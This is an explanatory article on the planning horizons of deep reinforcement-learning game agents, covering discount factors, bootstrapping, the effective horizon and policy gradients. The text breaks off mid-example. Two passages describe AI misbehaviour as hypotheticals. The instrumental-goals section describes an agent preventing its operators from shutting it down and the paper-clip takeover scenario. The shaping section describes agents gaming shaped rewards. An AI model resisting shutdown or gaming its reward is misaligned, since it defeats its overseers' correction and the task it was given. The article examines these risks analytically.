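# How far ahead deep reinforcement-learning game agents plan: discounting, search and model-free policies

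## What do game-playing reinforcement-learning agents learn?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in more of a numerical reward. In its pure form, nobody shows the agent the right move. The agent acts on its environment and receives a reward, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks that have many layers.

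Four game-playing agents come up often in arguments about whether trained AI systems would pursue long-term goals. OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the war-strategy game StarCraft II and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). AlphaZero and MuZero, also from DeepMind, play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero also plays Atari video games. It is harder to establish how far ahead any of these agents plans than how well it plays.

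### Policy, return and value

At each step of a game, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. During training, it also receives a reward after each action, though this is often zero. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames per second. Each time, it received about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could have seen, then chose an action such as moving, attacking or casting a spell.

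The agent learns a policy, a function that maps what it has observed to the probabilities of its next actions. OpenAI Five's policy used the whole history of observations, which matters because Dota 2 hides most of the map. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one game, after which the environment resets. Episodes vary widely in length. Berner and colleagues count about 20,000 steps in a 45-minute game of Dota 2, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess and 150 in a game of Go.

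Since rewards arrive at different times, the training algorithm needs a single number by which to compare one course of action with another. That number is the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor (γ), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

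The value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward expected from a situation if the agent keeps following its policy. A chess position in which the agent can force mate in two has a high value even though the agent has received no reward yet.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar each learned a policy and a value function together. In this method, called actor-critic, an action becomes more probable if it turns out better than the value function predicted, and less probable if it turns out worse. Only the policy chooses moves. AlphaStar's value function could be used only in training, because it took in information from both players' sides of the game, which no player has in a real match. Any foresight AlphaStar had during a match therefore had to come from its policy network.

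### Bootstrapping

If an agent wins after 20,000 steps, the learning algorithm has to work out which of them contributed to the win. The most direct method is to wait until the episode ends and then train the estimate for each situation on the return that actually followed. Murphy points out that these estimates are very noisy, because each return combines the effects of many chance events, and that no learning can happen until the episode is over.

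Bootstrapping means training a value estimate on a later value estimate instead of waiting for the final outcome. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the situation just left towards this target:

reward just received + γ × estimate for the situation just reached

A small example from Murphy shows how a reward at the end raises the estimated value of earlier moves. The agent stands in a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end. Leaving by the lower exit earns 1, and every other move earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9, all estimates start at zero, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. The table gives the estimated value of moving down from each cell.

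| | Three steps from the reward | Two steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After episode 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the agent wanders until it happens to leave by the lower exit. Only the last move's estimate rises, because every earlier move led to a cell whose estimate was still zero. In the second episode, the move from the middle cell leads to a cell worth 1, so that move's estimate becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the third, the first move leads to a cell worth 0.9, so its estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The first move never produced a reward itself, but it now has a value because a chain of estimates links it to one. Some methods speed this up, for instance by adding up the real rewards of several steps before using an estimate, but the principle is the same.

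Long games almost require this method. Early in the OpenAI Five project, the machines that played the training games collected whole games before passing on the data. By then the data could be several hours old, and updates based on it were often useless or destructive. The final system passed data on after every 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play. The game is not over at that point, so the training algorithm has to rely on the value function to estimate the rewards that come later.

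Bootstrapping is optional, and AlphaZero does not use it. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained its value estimates directly on the result of each finished game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained MuZero the same way on board games but used bootstrapping for Atari, where episodes can be long and points come during play. With bootstrapping, an error in the value estimate for a later state spreads to the estimates for earlier states. Murphy warns that with neural networks the process can even become unstable, because the training target moves whenever the network changes.

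### Self-play and human examples

An agent learning a competitive game needs opponents. In self-play, it plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Google DeepMind's project account, *AlphaStar* (2019), traces the idea to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers built in 1992. AlphaZero began with random moves and learned entirely from its own games. OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the rest.

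Training against older versions of itself helps an agent remember how to beat them. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that prefers rock loses to a successor that prefers paper, which loses to one that prefers scissors, and training can repeat this cycle without the agent improving. DeepMind found that even playing against a mixture of all past versions was not enough for StarCraft, so it trained AlphaStar in a league. The main agents learned to beat all the others, while "exploiter" agents specialised in finding weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

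AlphaStar first learned to predict the actions in recorded human games, and that alone produced a player better than 84% of ranked humans. Reinforcement learning came afterwards, with a penalty whenever the agent's action probabilities strayed from those it had learned by imitation. The reason, according to Vinyals and colleagues, is that an agent exploring on its own is very unlikely to find the exact series of instructions, thousands of steps long, that builds flying units and then uses them well. This makes it harder to infer AlphaStar's planning from its play, because an opening that pays off ten minutes later may be one that human players worked out and the network copied.

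### Shaped rewards and win-or-lose rewards

The simplest reward for a game is its result. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of each game. This reward measures exactly what the designers care about, but it is sparse, so in a long game the agent has almost nothing to learn from for most of its steps.

A shaped reward adds rewards along the way for things the designers believe are useful. OpenAI Five's shaped reward gave each hero 5 for winning, subtracted 1 for dying, and included terms for experience, health, enemy towers and much else. It also gave 0.006 for each unit of gold, so about 830 gold brought a hero as much reward as winning, before OpenAI adjusted the rewards for the stage of the game and for sharing among teammates.

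A well-known risk of shaping is that the agent learns to collect the extra reward instead of trying to win. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over. One mathematical form of shaping provably avoids this, but OpenAI Five's reward followed it only loosely, so the guarantee did not apply. In the StarCraft experiments in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), an agent trained with a win-or-lose reward did well against weak computer opponents but rather poorly against strong ones. When the reward was the game's built-in score, the agent sometimes kept raising its score and missed its best chance to attack the enemy base.

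Berner and colleagues also trained a Dota 2 agent with only the win-or-lose reward, in a small-scale run. It learned far more slowly than an agent with the shaped reward, but still reached a rating of 155 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written program scores 100. After watching its games, they judged that it played less effectively at the beginning and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. This pattern is consistent with the agent learning from the final reward in the last part of the game first, as in the corridor, but their observation is too informal to establish the cause.

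### Agents with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that predicts what an action will lead to. A model-free agent is trained without an explicit model and learns its policy or value function directly from experience. Other agents have a model and can use it for search, which means explicitly exploring possible sequences of future actions before acting.

OpenAI Five was model-free: its network turned observations directly into action probabilities. AlphaStar was also model-free, and *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that it used no search-based planning. AlphaZero was given the rules of the game, which amount to a perfect simulator, and examined possible continuations before every move. MuZero searched in a similar way, but it used a model learned from play instead of the rules.

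Although OpenAI Five trained inside a simulator, the Dota 2 game engine, it could not use the engine to try a move, see the result and take the move back. "Model-free" means that an agent has no separate, purpose-built predictor. Training may still have produced some internal look-ahead, meaning computation inside the network that represents future actions or states and influences the present choice.

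### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps to achieve other goals. Resources, information and continued operation are the usual examples, since they help with almost any goal. In Dota 2, collecting gold is an instrumental goal. Gold does not count towards victory, but it buys items that make heroes stronger, which helps them destroy the enemy base.

An example from outside the game would be an agent that prevents its operators from shutting it down, because it can't score points once it is switched off. The logic is the same as with gold, except that the obstacle is now in the physical world. Murphy repeats a more drastic example, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper-clip factory and kills people because it needs the resources.

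OpenAI Five gathered gold, but this is weaker evidence of an instrumental goal than it seems. Gold earned reward as soon as it was collected, so the agent had a reason to gather it even if nothing in the network connected gold with winning. A hand-written script also decided which items to buy. The agent's behaviour in matches would look the same whether or not the network had made that connection. The win-or-lose run gives clearer evidence on this point, because gold itself earned no reward there and any pressure towards gathering it had to come from its effect on the result.

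The planning horizon, the distance into the future over which consequences can shape present choices, matters to arguments about AI risk. The worry is that capable agents will acquire resources and resist shutdown because both are useful for nearly every goal. Such acts usually sacrifice something now for a benefit that comes later, sometimes much later. An agent learns a plan with a delayed benefit only if something in training or in its own computation connects the act to the benefit. In training, this can be a discount factor close enough to 1, an unbroken chain of value estimates, or a shaped reward for the intermediate step. In the agent's own computation, it can be a search that extends to the benefit, or internal look-ahead that is harder to observe. If all of these fall short of the delay, an agent may play at world-champion level and still have no way to discover the plan. Its failure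 to seek power would then be poor evidence about agents with longer planning horizons.

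## How far ahead does a discount factor make an agent look?

A reward t steps away has weight γ^t in the return. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. The weights shrink smoothly and never reach zero, so defining an agent's horizon requires choosing a cut-off.

### Three cut-offs

The discount horizon is the sum of all the weights. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. Its return is

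G = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Multiplying G by γ gives the same series without its first term. Hence G − γG = 1, and

G = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of equal rewards is worth exactly as much as 100 undiscounted rewards. Rewards beyond this 100-step discount horizon still carry about 37% of the total weight.

The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts half as much. Solving γ^t = 0.5 gives

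t = ln 0.5 / ln γ

A third cut-off is the point after which all the remaining reward together is worth less than some small amount ε. If no single reward is larger than R, everything from step T onwards is worth at most γ^T·R/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to ε gives

T = ln(ε(1 − γ)/R) / ln γ

With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, T is about 916 steps. A planner can stop at such a horizon and lose only a small, chosen amount of return. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) credits this result to Kearns and colleagues.

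In the table, ε is 1% of the largest possible return, so the last formula becomes ln 0.01 / ln γ. The times in brackets are for Atari games at a common rate of 15 decisions a second.

| γ | Discount horizon | Half-life | All later reward worth at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps (0.7 s) | 6.6 steps (0.4 s) | 44 steps (2.9 s) |
| 0.99 | 100 steps (6.7 s) | 69 steps (4.6 s) | 458 steps (31 s) |
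| 0.997 | 333 steps (22 s) | 231 steps (15 s) | 1,533 steps (1 min 42 s) |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps (11 min) | 6,931 steps (7.7 min) | 46,049 steps (51 min) |

When a discount factor is close to 1, small changes to it have a large effect on the discount horizon. Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.9999, an increase of about 1%, makes the horizon a hundred times longer.

How far ahead a discount factor makes an agent look in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. At 15 decisions a second, γ = 0.99 gives a discount horizon of 6.7 seconds. At two decisions a second, the same γ gives 50 seconds, and in chess it gives 100 moves, which is longer than a typical game. Keeping the same half-life in seconds when moving from 15 decisions a second to two would require lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.93. The discount factors of two agents can therefore be meaningfully compared only if their steps last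 equally long.

The size of a reward matters too. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives in 458 steps is worth about as much as a reward of 1 now. If the only reward is the result of the game, discounting shrinks wins and losses alike. A win 1,000 steps away is then worth about 0.00004, which is still more than a loss, but in practice errors in a learned value function can easily be larger than this difference.

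### Discounting as a chance that the game ends

Another way to read γ is as the probability that the game continues after each step. If a game without discounting ends with probability 1 − γ after every step, the agent is still playing after t steps with probability γ^t, so on average it collects γ^t times the reward at that point. Adding this up over all steps gives exactly the discounted return. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, show that every action has the same value in this game as in the discounted one, in every situation and under any policy. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, use the same fact to replace γ in their mathematics with an extra state in which the game is over.

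With γ = 0.99, the imaginary game has a 1% chance of ending after each step and lasts 100 steps on average. The discount horizon is thus the average length of such a game, and the half-life is the time by which half of such games have ended. This interpretation applies only to values. Discounting does not shorten the real game, and the agent need not represent any risk of that game ending.

A constant, known risk leads to exponential discounting. Fedus and colleagues build on a proof that if the risk is constant but unknown, one natural kind of uncertainty about it gives hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after t steps has weight 1/(1 + ct) for some constant c. These weights fall quickly at first and slowly later, and their sum is infinite, so they have no finite equivalent of 1/(1 − γ).

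Hyperbolic discounting fits many measurements of people and animals. Someone may prefer $1 million today to $1.1 million tomorrow, yet prefer $1.1 million in 366 days to $1 million in 365. An exponential discounter can't have both preferences, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction.

Fedus and colleagues built an Atari agent that learned values for many discount factors at once and combined them to approximate hyperbolic discounting. It beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned the same set of values and chose actions using those for only one discount factor did nearly as well. The benefit in Atari seems to come almost entirely from learning about several horizons together, which gives the network more to learn from, rather than from choosing actions hyperbolically.

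### Discount horizon, episode length, search depth and plan length

In a hypothetical maze game, every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The agent's discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives it a discount horizon of 100 steps, and before each move it searches to a depth of five steps. To reach a reward behind a locked door, it must first fetch a key, and the full plan takes 40 steps.

The agent can complete the errand even though its search never reaches the door. It only needs a value function that assigns higher values to positions closer to the key, which it can learn by bootstrapping. It can then take 40 well-directed steps without representing all 40 at once.

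Episode length limits what training can reward. If the designers raised γ to 0.9999, the discount horizon would be 10,000 steps, but the return would still include no rewards from after step 1,000. It is also common for the discount horizon to be shorter than the episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes agents that adjust the settings of an optimisation program while it runs. With γ = 0.99, they did well on small problems but failed badly on large ones, which take more steps. To explain this, the paper conjectures that performance drops when the discount horizon is shorter than the episode.

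*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests how well networks that predict the results of actions can rank plans, including when they predict fewer steps than the plan needs. The test mixes an expert's action sequence with 100 random ones and ranks them all by their predicted results, with 0% as the top rank. When the goal was 20 steps away and the model predicted only five, the expert's sequence ranked at 33% or 37% on average, depending on how the model had learned. Predicting ten steps improved this to about 16%, and predicting all 20 brought it to 0%. On one task, closing a drawer, the five-step ranking was worse than chance. The first five steps of a good 20-step plan may not look good yet, so a shallow search needs a reliable estimate of what comes afterwards.

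### The effective horizon as a property of the environment

Many papers call 1/(1 − γ) the "effective horizon" of an agent. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), for example, refers to an effective task horizon set by the discount factor. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the term to mean, roughly, how many steps of exhaustive search an environment requires before random play is good enough to judge the rest. Their definition works with γ = 1, so it does not depend on how much an agent discounts.

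The definition rests on a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), for environments where the same actions always have the same results. GORP chooses its first move as follows:

1. List every possible sequence of k actions. With A available actions, there are A^k of them.
2. Play out each sequence, then continue with random actions until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the total rewards.
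3. Find the sequence with the highest average and keep only its first action.

GORP then replays that action, chooses the second move in the same way, and continues until it has fixed all T moves of the episode. Since it runs A^k × m episodes of T steps for each of T moves, the total cost is T²·A^k·m steps. This can also be written as T²·A^H, where

H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. Suppose there are four actions. If looking one step ahead takes 64 random games per action, then H = 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. If looking two steps ahead takes only four random games per sequence, then H = 2 + log₄ 4 = 3, and the deeper search needs fewer games in total. H therefore combines the depth of the search with the difficulty of telling good moves from bad ones by random play.

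A mountain race described by Karwowski and Douglas shows why one step is sometimes too few. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path forks once. On the ridge, one fork leads to a quick finish worth 1 and the other into a chasm worth 0. Both forest forks lead to a slower finish, worth ¾ on average. Under random play the ridge averages ½ and the forest ¾, so GORP with k = 1 chooses the forest. With k = 2 it tries the ridge followed by the fork to the quick finish, finds a value of 1 and correctly chooses the ridge.

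A distant reward does not by itself make the effective horizon long. Laidlaw and colleagues compare three artificial environments:

- In the first, exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward. Random play almost never finds it, and H is about as long as the episode.
- In the second, every correct action earns 1 at once. H is small and hardly grows with the length of the episode.
- The third has the same rewards as the second but pays them all at the end. H stays just as small, because a correct first move still raises the final score on average, whatever random moves follow.

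An older measure, the effective planning window, ignores all rewards beyond the steps searched. In the third environment, this window is as long as the whole episode. The comparison matters for interpreting game agents because a policy can learn to act for a reward hundreds of steps away, even if no search during training or play looked that far ahead.

In some environments, one step of search is always enough in principle. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* for tasks in which actions have deterministic results, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the only reward is success or failure at the end. The value of an action under random play is then the probability that random play after it ends in success. As long as the agent picks an action whose probability is above zero, success remains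 possible, and at the last step the agent achieves it. The theorem doesn't apply to the mountain race because the slower finish there is worth ¾ instead of 0 or 1.

However, the theorem assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. If only one sequence in a trillion succeeds, the right first move has a tiny advantage that would take an enormous number of random games to detect. H takes that number into account. The theorem also doesn't cover an opponent who adapts, because a chess move that wins against most replies can lose to the one good reply.

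### How much foresight common benchmarks demand

Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE to measure the effective horizon in real benchmarks. It contains 155 environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of computer-generated video games), and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They used a program to work through every reachable state and action in each environment, so they could calculate the optimal policy exactly. They then trained agents for up to five million steps with two standard model-free algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO, which was also used to train OpenAI Five, adjusts a policy directly, and DQN learns a value for each action.

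In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could play optimally by choosing the action with the best average result when all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. In those 15, searching a few steps ahead and then using the random-play values would also have produced an optimal policy.

The effective horizon also gives an estimate of how many training steps an algorithm needs. The table compares it with two alternatives. The correlations show how well each measure ranked the solved environments by how much training they took. The percentages show how often each measure correctly predicted whether the algorithm would solve an environment.

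| Measure | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Correct predictions, PPO | Correct predictions, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for the episode length | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Effective planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

The correlations are impressive, since the amounts of training the two algorithms need have a correlation of only 0.77 with each other. The percentages are less impressive, because PPO solved 61% of the environments and DQN 75%, so a rule that always predicted success would be right that often. The researchers also chose the cut-off between "solved" and "unsolved" to fit the same data. For DQN, the effective horizon is barely better than the planning window at predicting which environments are solved.

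The measure fails in a 15-second version of Pong, where it implies about five billion training steps but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks, after learning to hit the ball, reused that skill in each rally. The measure leaves out such reuse because GORP has to learn every move separately.

Most environments used in practice involve chance. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues modified BRIDGE so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. In more than half of the modified environments, choosing actions by their values under random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible return. GORP no longer worked well, because it couldn't return to exactly the same state to try another action.

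They therefore designed an algorithm, SQIRL, which explores at random and trains a neural network to estimate the random-play values. It then improves these estimates in at most four rounds, each looking one step further ahead. The new definition of the effective horizon is k + log_A(1/Δ²), where Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best. Δ is squared because halving the difference between two averages roughly quadruples the number of samples needed to tell them apart.

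SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. The researchers tuned its settings separately for each environment, so these results don't establish it as a practical rival, but they show that random exploration and very shallow look-ahead are enough for many of the tasks used to test deep reinforcement learning.

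BRIDGE probably understates how far ahead an agent must look in full games. To keep the number of states manageable, it limits episodes to between 10 and 200 steps and runs most of its Atari versions at two actions a second. At that rate, a 10-step episode covers five seconds of play. The upper bound on Breakout's effective horizon rises from 4.1 for 10-step episodes to 17.3 for 50 steps and 114.9 for 200.

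Nobody could calculate the effective horizon for full Atari games of up to 30 minutes, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared the algorithms' scores instead. GORP, which looked only one action ahead before playing at random, beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and one of them in three more. PPO and DQN used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a discount horizon of 6.7 seconds. When the games included chance, SQIRL beat both in three of six games and lost to both in two. Good scores in these games are therefore weak evidence of long-range planning, though a network may still look further ahead than its task requires. Dota 2, StarCraft II, chess and Go are not in BRIDGE, and their effective horizons could be much longer.

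Tasks that do require long, exact sequences of actions are much harder for standard methods. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents on recordings of up to a billion steps from four difficult simulated robot tasks. Four standard methods all failed completely at the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes.

Park and colleagues built a combination lock in which one wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They set the discount factor, γ, to 1 to rule out discounting as a cause of failure. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 steps, performance still fell faster for an agent that bootstrapped after every step than for one that bootstrapped after every 64. The researchers attribute this to errors that accumulate each time bootstrapping passes a value estimate back. So even when a discount factor close to 1 makes distant rewards count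 in the return, the agent can fail to learn which early actions lead to them.

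## Is the discount factor the agent's own time preference?

In economics, a person's time preference is how much less they value a benefit because it arrives later. Discounting in reinforcement learning has the same mathematical form, so it is natural to read γ as part of the goal, which would mean that an agent trained with γ = 0.99 learns to prefer earlier rewards. On another reading, the designers want the highest total score, no matter when the points come, and they set γ below 1 only because this makes learning easier.

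The second reading fits common practice better. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) note that researchers usually score Atari agents with a discount factor of 1 but train them with a smaller one. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) trained simulated robots with various discount factors and judged them all by their undiscounted reward.

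### Evaluation discount and guidance discount

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives the discount factor's two roles separate symbols. The evaluation discount, γ_eval, belongs to the task and determines how good a policy is. The planning algorithm uses the guidance discount, γ, which the designer may set to any value up to γ_eval.

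In their setting, the agent tries every action in every state n times and builds a model from the results. It then computes the policy that would be optimal in this model under γ. The planning loss is the return that this policy gives up compared with the best possible one, when both run in the real environment and γ_eval measures the result. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R·(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²)·√( ln(2·S·A·N_γ / δ) / 2n )

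Here R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N_γ is the number of policies that are optimal under γ for at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon than the task requires. It equals R times the difference between the two discount horizons. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, that is R × (100 − 10) = 90R, and it falls to zero when γ = γ_eval.

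The second term is the loss from planning with a faulty model, and it grows with γ for two reasons. First, the model's errors accumulate over a longer planned path. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by 100. Second, more policies can be optimal when γ is larger. At γ = 0, only one can be (barring ties), which is to take the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ approaches 1, the number rises to at least A^(S−2) for S states and A actions. With ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. When there are more candidates, one is more likely to look best only because of flukes in the data. This is overfitting, which also happens when a statistician fits a complicated curve to a few points.

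Four times as much data halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The best compromise therefore moves towards γ_eval as data accumulate.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5 to 50 recordings of ten random steps each. As γ increased, the loss fell and then rose. The best γ was higher when the agent had more recordings, though on average it stayed below 0.65. They found a similar pattern in a search algorithm that had an accurate simulator but could try only a limited number of continuations. A fairly shallow search scored best with 5,000 simulated continuations per move, and the best depth increased with 20,000 continuations and again with 100,000.

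The bound explains the direction of the effect much better than its size. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated the bound for the same kind of environment. It was lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than about 50,000 samples of each action, and at γ = γ_eval with more than about 900,000. It was lowest at an intermediate value only between those figures, although intermediate values worked best in practice with a tiny fraction of that many samples.

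Arumugam and colleagues also left γ unchanged and made the planner assume that some of its actions would be random. More randomness worked much like a lower γ. A moderate amount gave the best results, and the best amount fell as the model improved. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lower γ helps because it expresses the right preference. More data would also be an odd reason to care more about the distant future, though it can let an agent plan further ahead.

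### Discounting as regularisation

Regularisation is any change to training that stops a learner from fitting limited data too closely. Amit and colleagues proved that lowering γ in bootstrapped value learning is equivalent to a familiar kind of regularisation. The ordinary update changes the estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. The same quantity can be written as

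(γ/γ_eval) · [ (γ_eval/γ)·r + γ_eval·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

The expression in brackets is an update with the higher discount γ_eval, slightly larger rewards and one additional term. That term pulls each estimate towards zero in proportion to its size, as a penalty on the squared estimate would. With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards grow by 10%, the learning rate falls by about 9%, and the additional term is a tenth of the estimate.

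A learner with γ = 0.9 and a learner with γ = 0.99 plus this penalty thus pass through exactly the same sequence of network weights, so no one could tell from the finished value network which description is right. Both learners also undervalue distant rewards to the same degree. Designers choose γ to aid training, but it can still change what the agent learns to do.

In the robot experiments, a γ of around 0.99 gave the best undiscounted scores when the agent had the maximum of 200,000 steps of experience. Lower values generally did better with fewer steps. In small grid worlds, lowering γ helped most when data were scarce and spread evenly over the states, and when the agent moved slowly from one part of the environment to another. In these grid worlds, an ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters helped about as much.

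### Where γ enters policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, adjust a policy directly according to how well its actions turn out. More distant rewards usually add more noise to the estimate of what one action achieved, because many other actions and chance events also affect those rewards.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define the goal as the total reward without any discount. They introduce γ afterwards, as a way to reduce this noise at the price of some systematic error. Their method first calculates, for every step, how much better things went than the value function predicted:

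d_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

It then adds up these differences, with a second setting λ between 0 and 1:

advantage of the action at step t = d_t + γλ·d_{t+1} + (γλ)²·d_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the estimate depends on one real reward and the value function, while with λ = 1 it uses all the later rewards. Lowering λ causes systematic error only if the value function is inaccurate, but lowering γ causes it even if the value function is perfect, because the discounted value leaves out delayed effects. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the temporal-difference errors count for about 17 steps, but the values used to compute them reflect rewards over a discount horizon of 100 steps.

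A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995. Each simulation time step lasted 0.01 seconds, so the discount horizon was only one to two seconds, while episodes could last 20 seconds. The robot still learned a stable gait that could continue far beyond that horizon. It earned reward for its forward speed at every time step, so it did not need to look 20 seconds ahead to have a reason to keep walking.

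### The missing factor γ^t

Most policy-gradient methods depart from the discounted goal in another way. The correct gradient of the discounted return, meaning the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise it fastest, is the average over episodes of

Σ_t γ^t · Q(s_t, a_t) · ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t)

Q(s_t, a_t) is the discounted return expected after the action a_t, and the last factor is the direction that makes this action more probable. Discounting occurs both inside Q, where it reduces the weight of rewards that come long after the action, and in the factor γ^t, which reduces the weight of the whole decision if it comes late in the episode. In a long game, γ^t would therefore leave nearly all decisions with almost no training.

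In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO. All of them omit the outer factor, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them mentions it. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) lists stability and less noise as the usual reasons for the omission.

A game with two decisions illustrates the mathematical problem. The agent continues past the first decision with probability p and then chooses the winning action with probability q, which earns 1. The expected undiscounted return is pq, and its gradient with respect to (p, q) is (q, p). The expected discounted return is γpq, and its gradient is (γq, γp). Without the outer factor, the update is (γq, p), because the reward is still one step away at the first decision but not at the second. No function has this gradient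 when γ is less than 1, because differentiating the first component by q gives γ and differentiating the second by p gives 1, and the two results would have to be equal.

Nota and Thomas also constructed a case in which omitting γ^t leads to the worst possible policy. The agent must use the same action probabilities in every state, and γ is 0. In the first state, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. In the second state, the right action loses 2 but leads to a reward of 100, while the wrong one earns 2 but leads to a loss of 100. With the correct discounted update, only the first state counts, and the agent learns the right action. Without γ^t, the second state also counts, and its misleading immediate reward outweighs the first state's, so the agent learns to always choose the wrong action. Its discounted return is then −1 and its total reward is −99, both the lowest possible.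 *Revisiting Estimation Bias in Policy Gradients for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another example in which omitting γ^t produces a much worse result.

These are constructed cases, and Nota and Thomas regard it as an open question why the methods work well in many applications. Their theorem concerns the plain update with exact values. PPO follows the gradient of a temporary objective that it calculates from each batch of data, so the theorem does not directly describe the whole algorithm. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as an imperfect approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return.

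Because of the omission, every decision counts fully in training and is assessed by what follows over roughly the next discount horizon. In a long game, this horizon moves forward with the agent. Training therefore does not push the agent to maximise the game's return discounted from the first move.

### How a near-sighted agent can carry out a long plan

Suppose an agent can build a bridge by laying 100 planks, one per step. Finishing the bridge earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Before any step, the agent can instead sell its planks for a reward of 0.02, which also ends the episode. With γ = 0.5, the agent's discount horizon is two steps.

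First, the designers give a reward of 0.1 for each plank. Laying all the planks is then worth about 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 at the start, ten times as much as selling. Laying remains better than selling at every step, so the best policy lays 100 planks in a row, 50 times its discount horizon.

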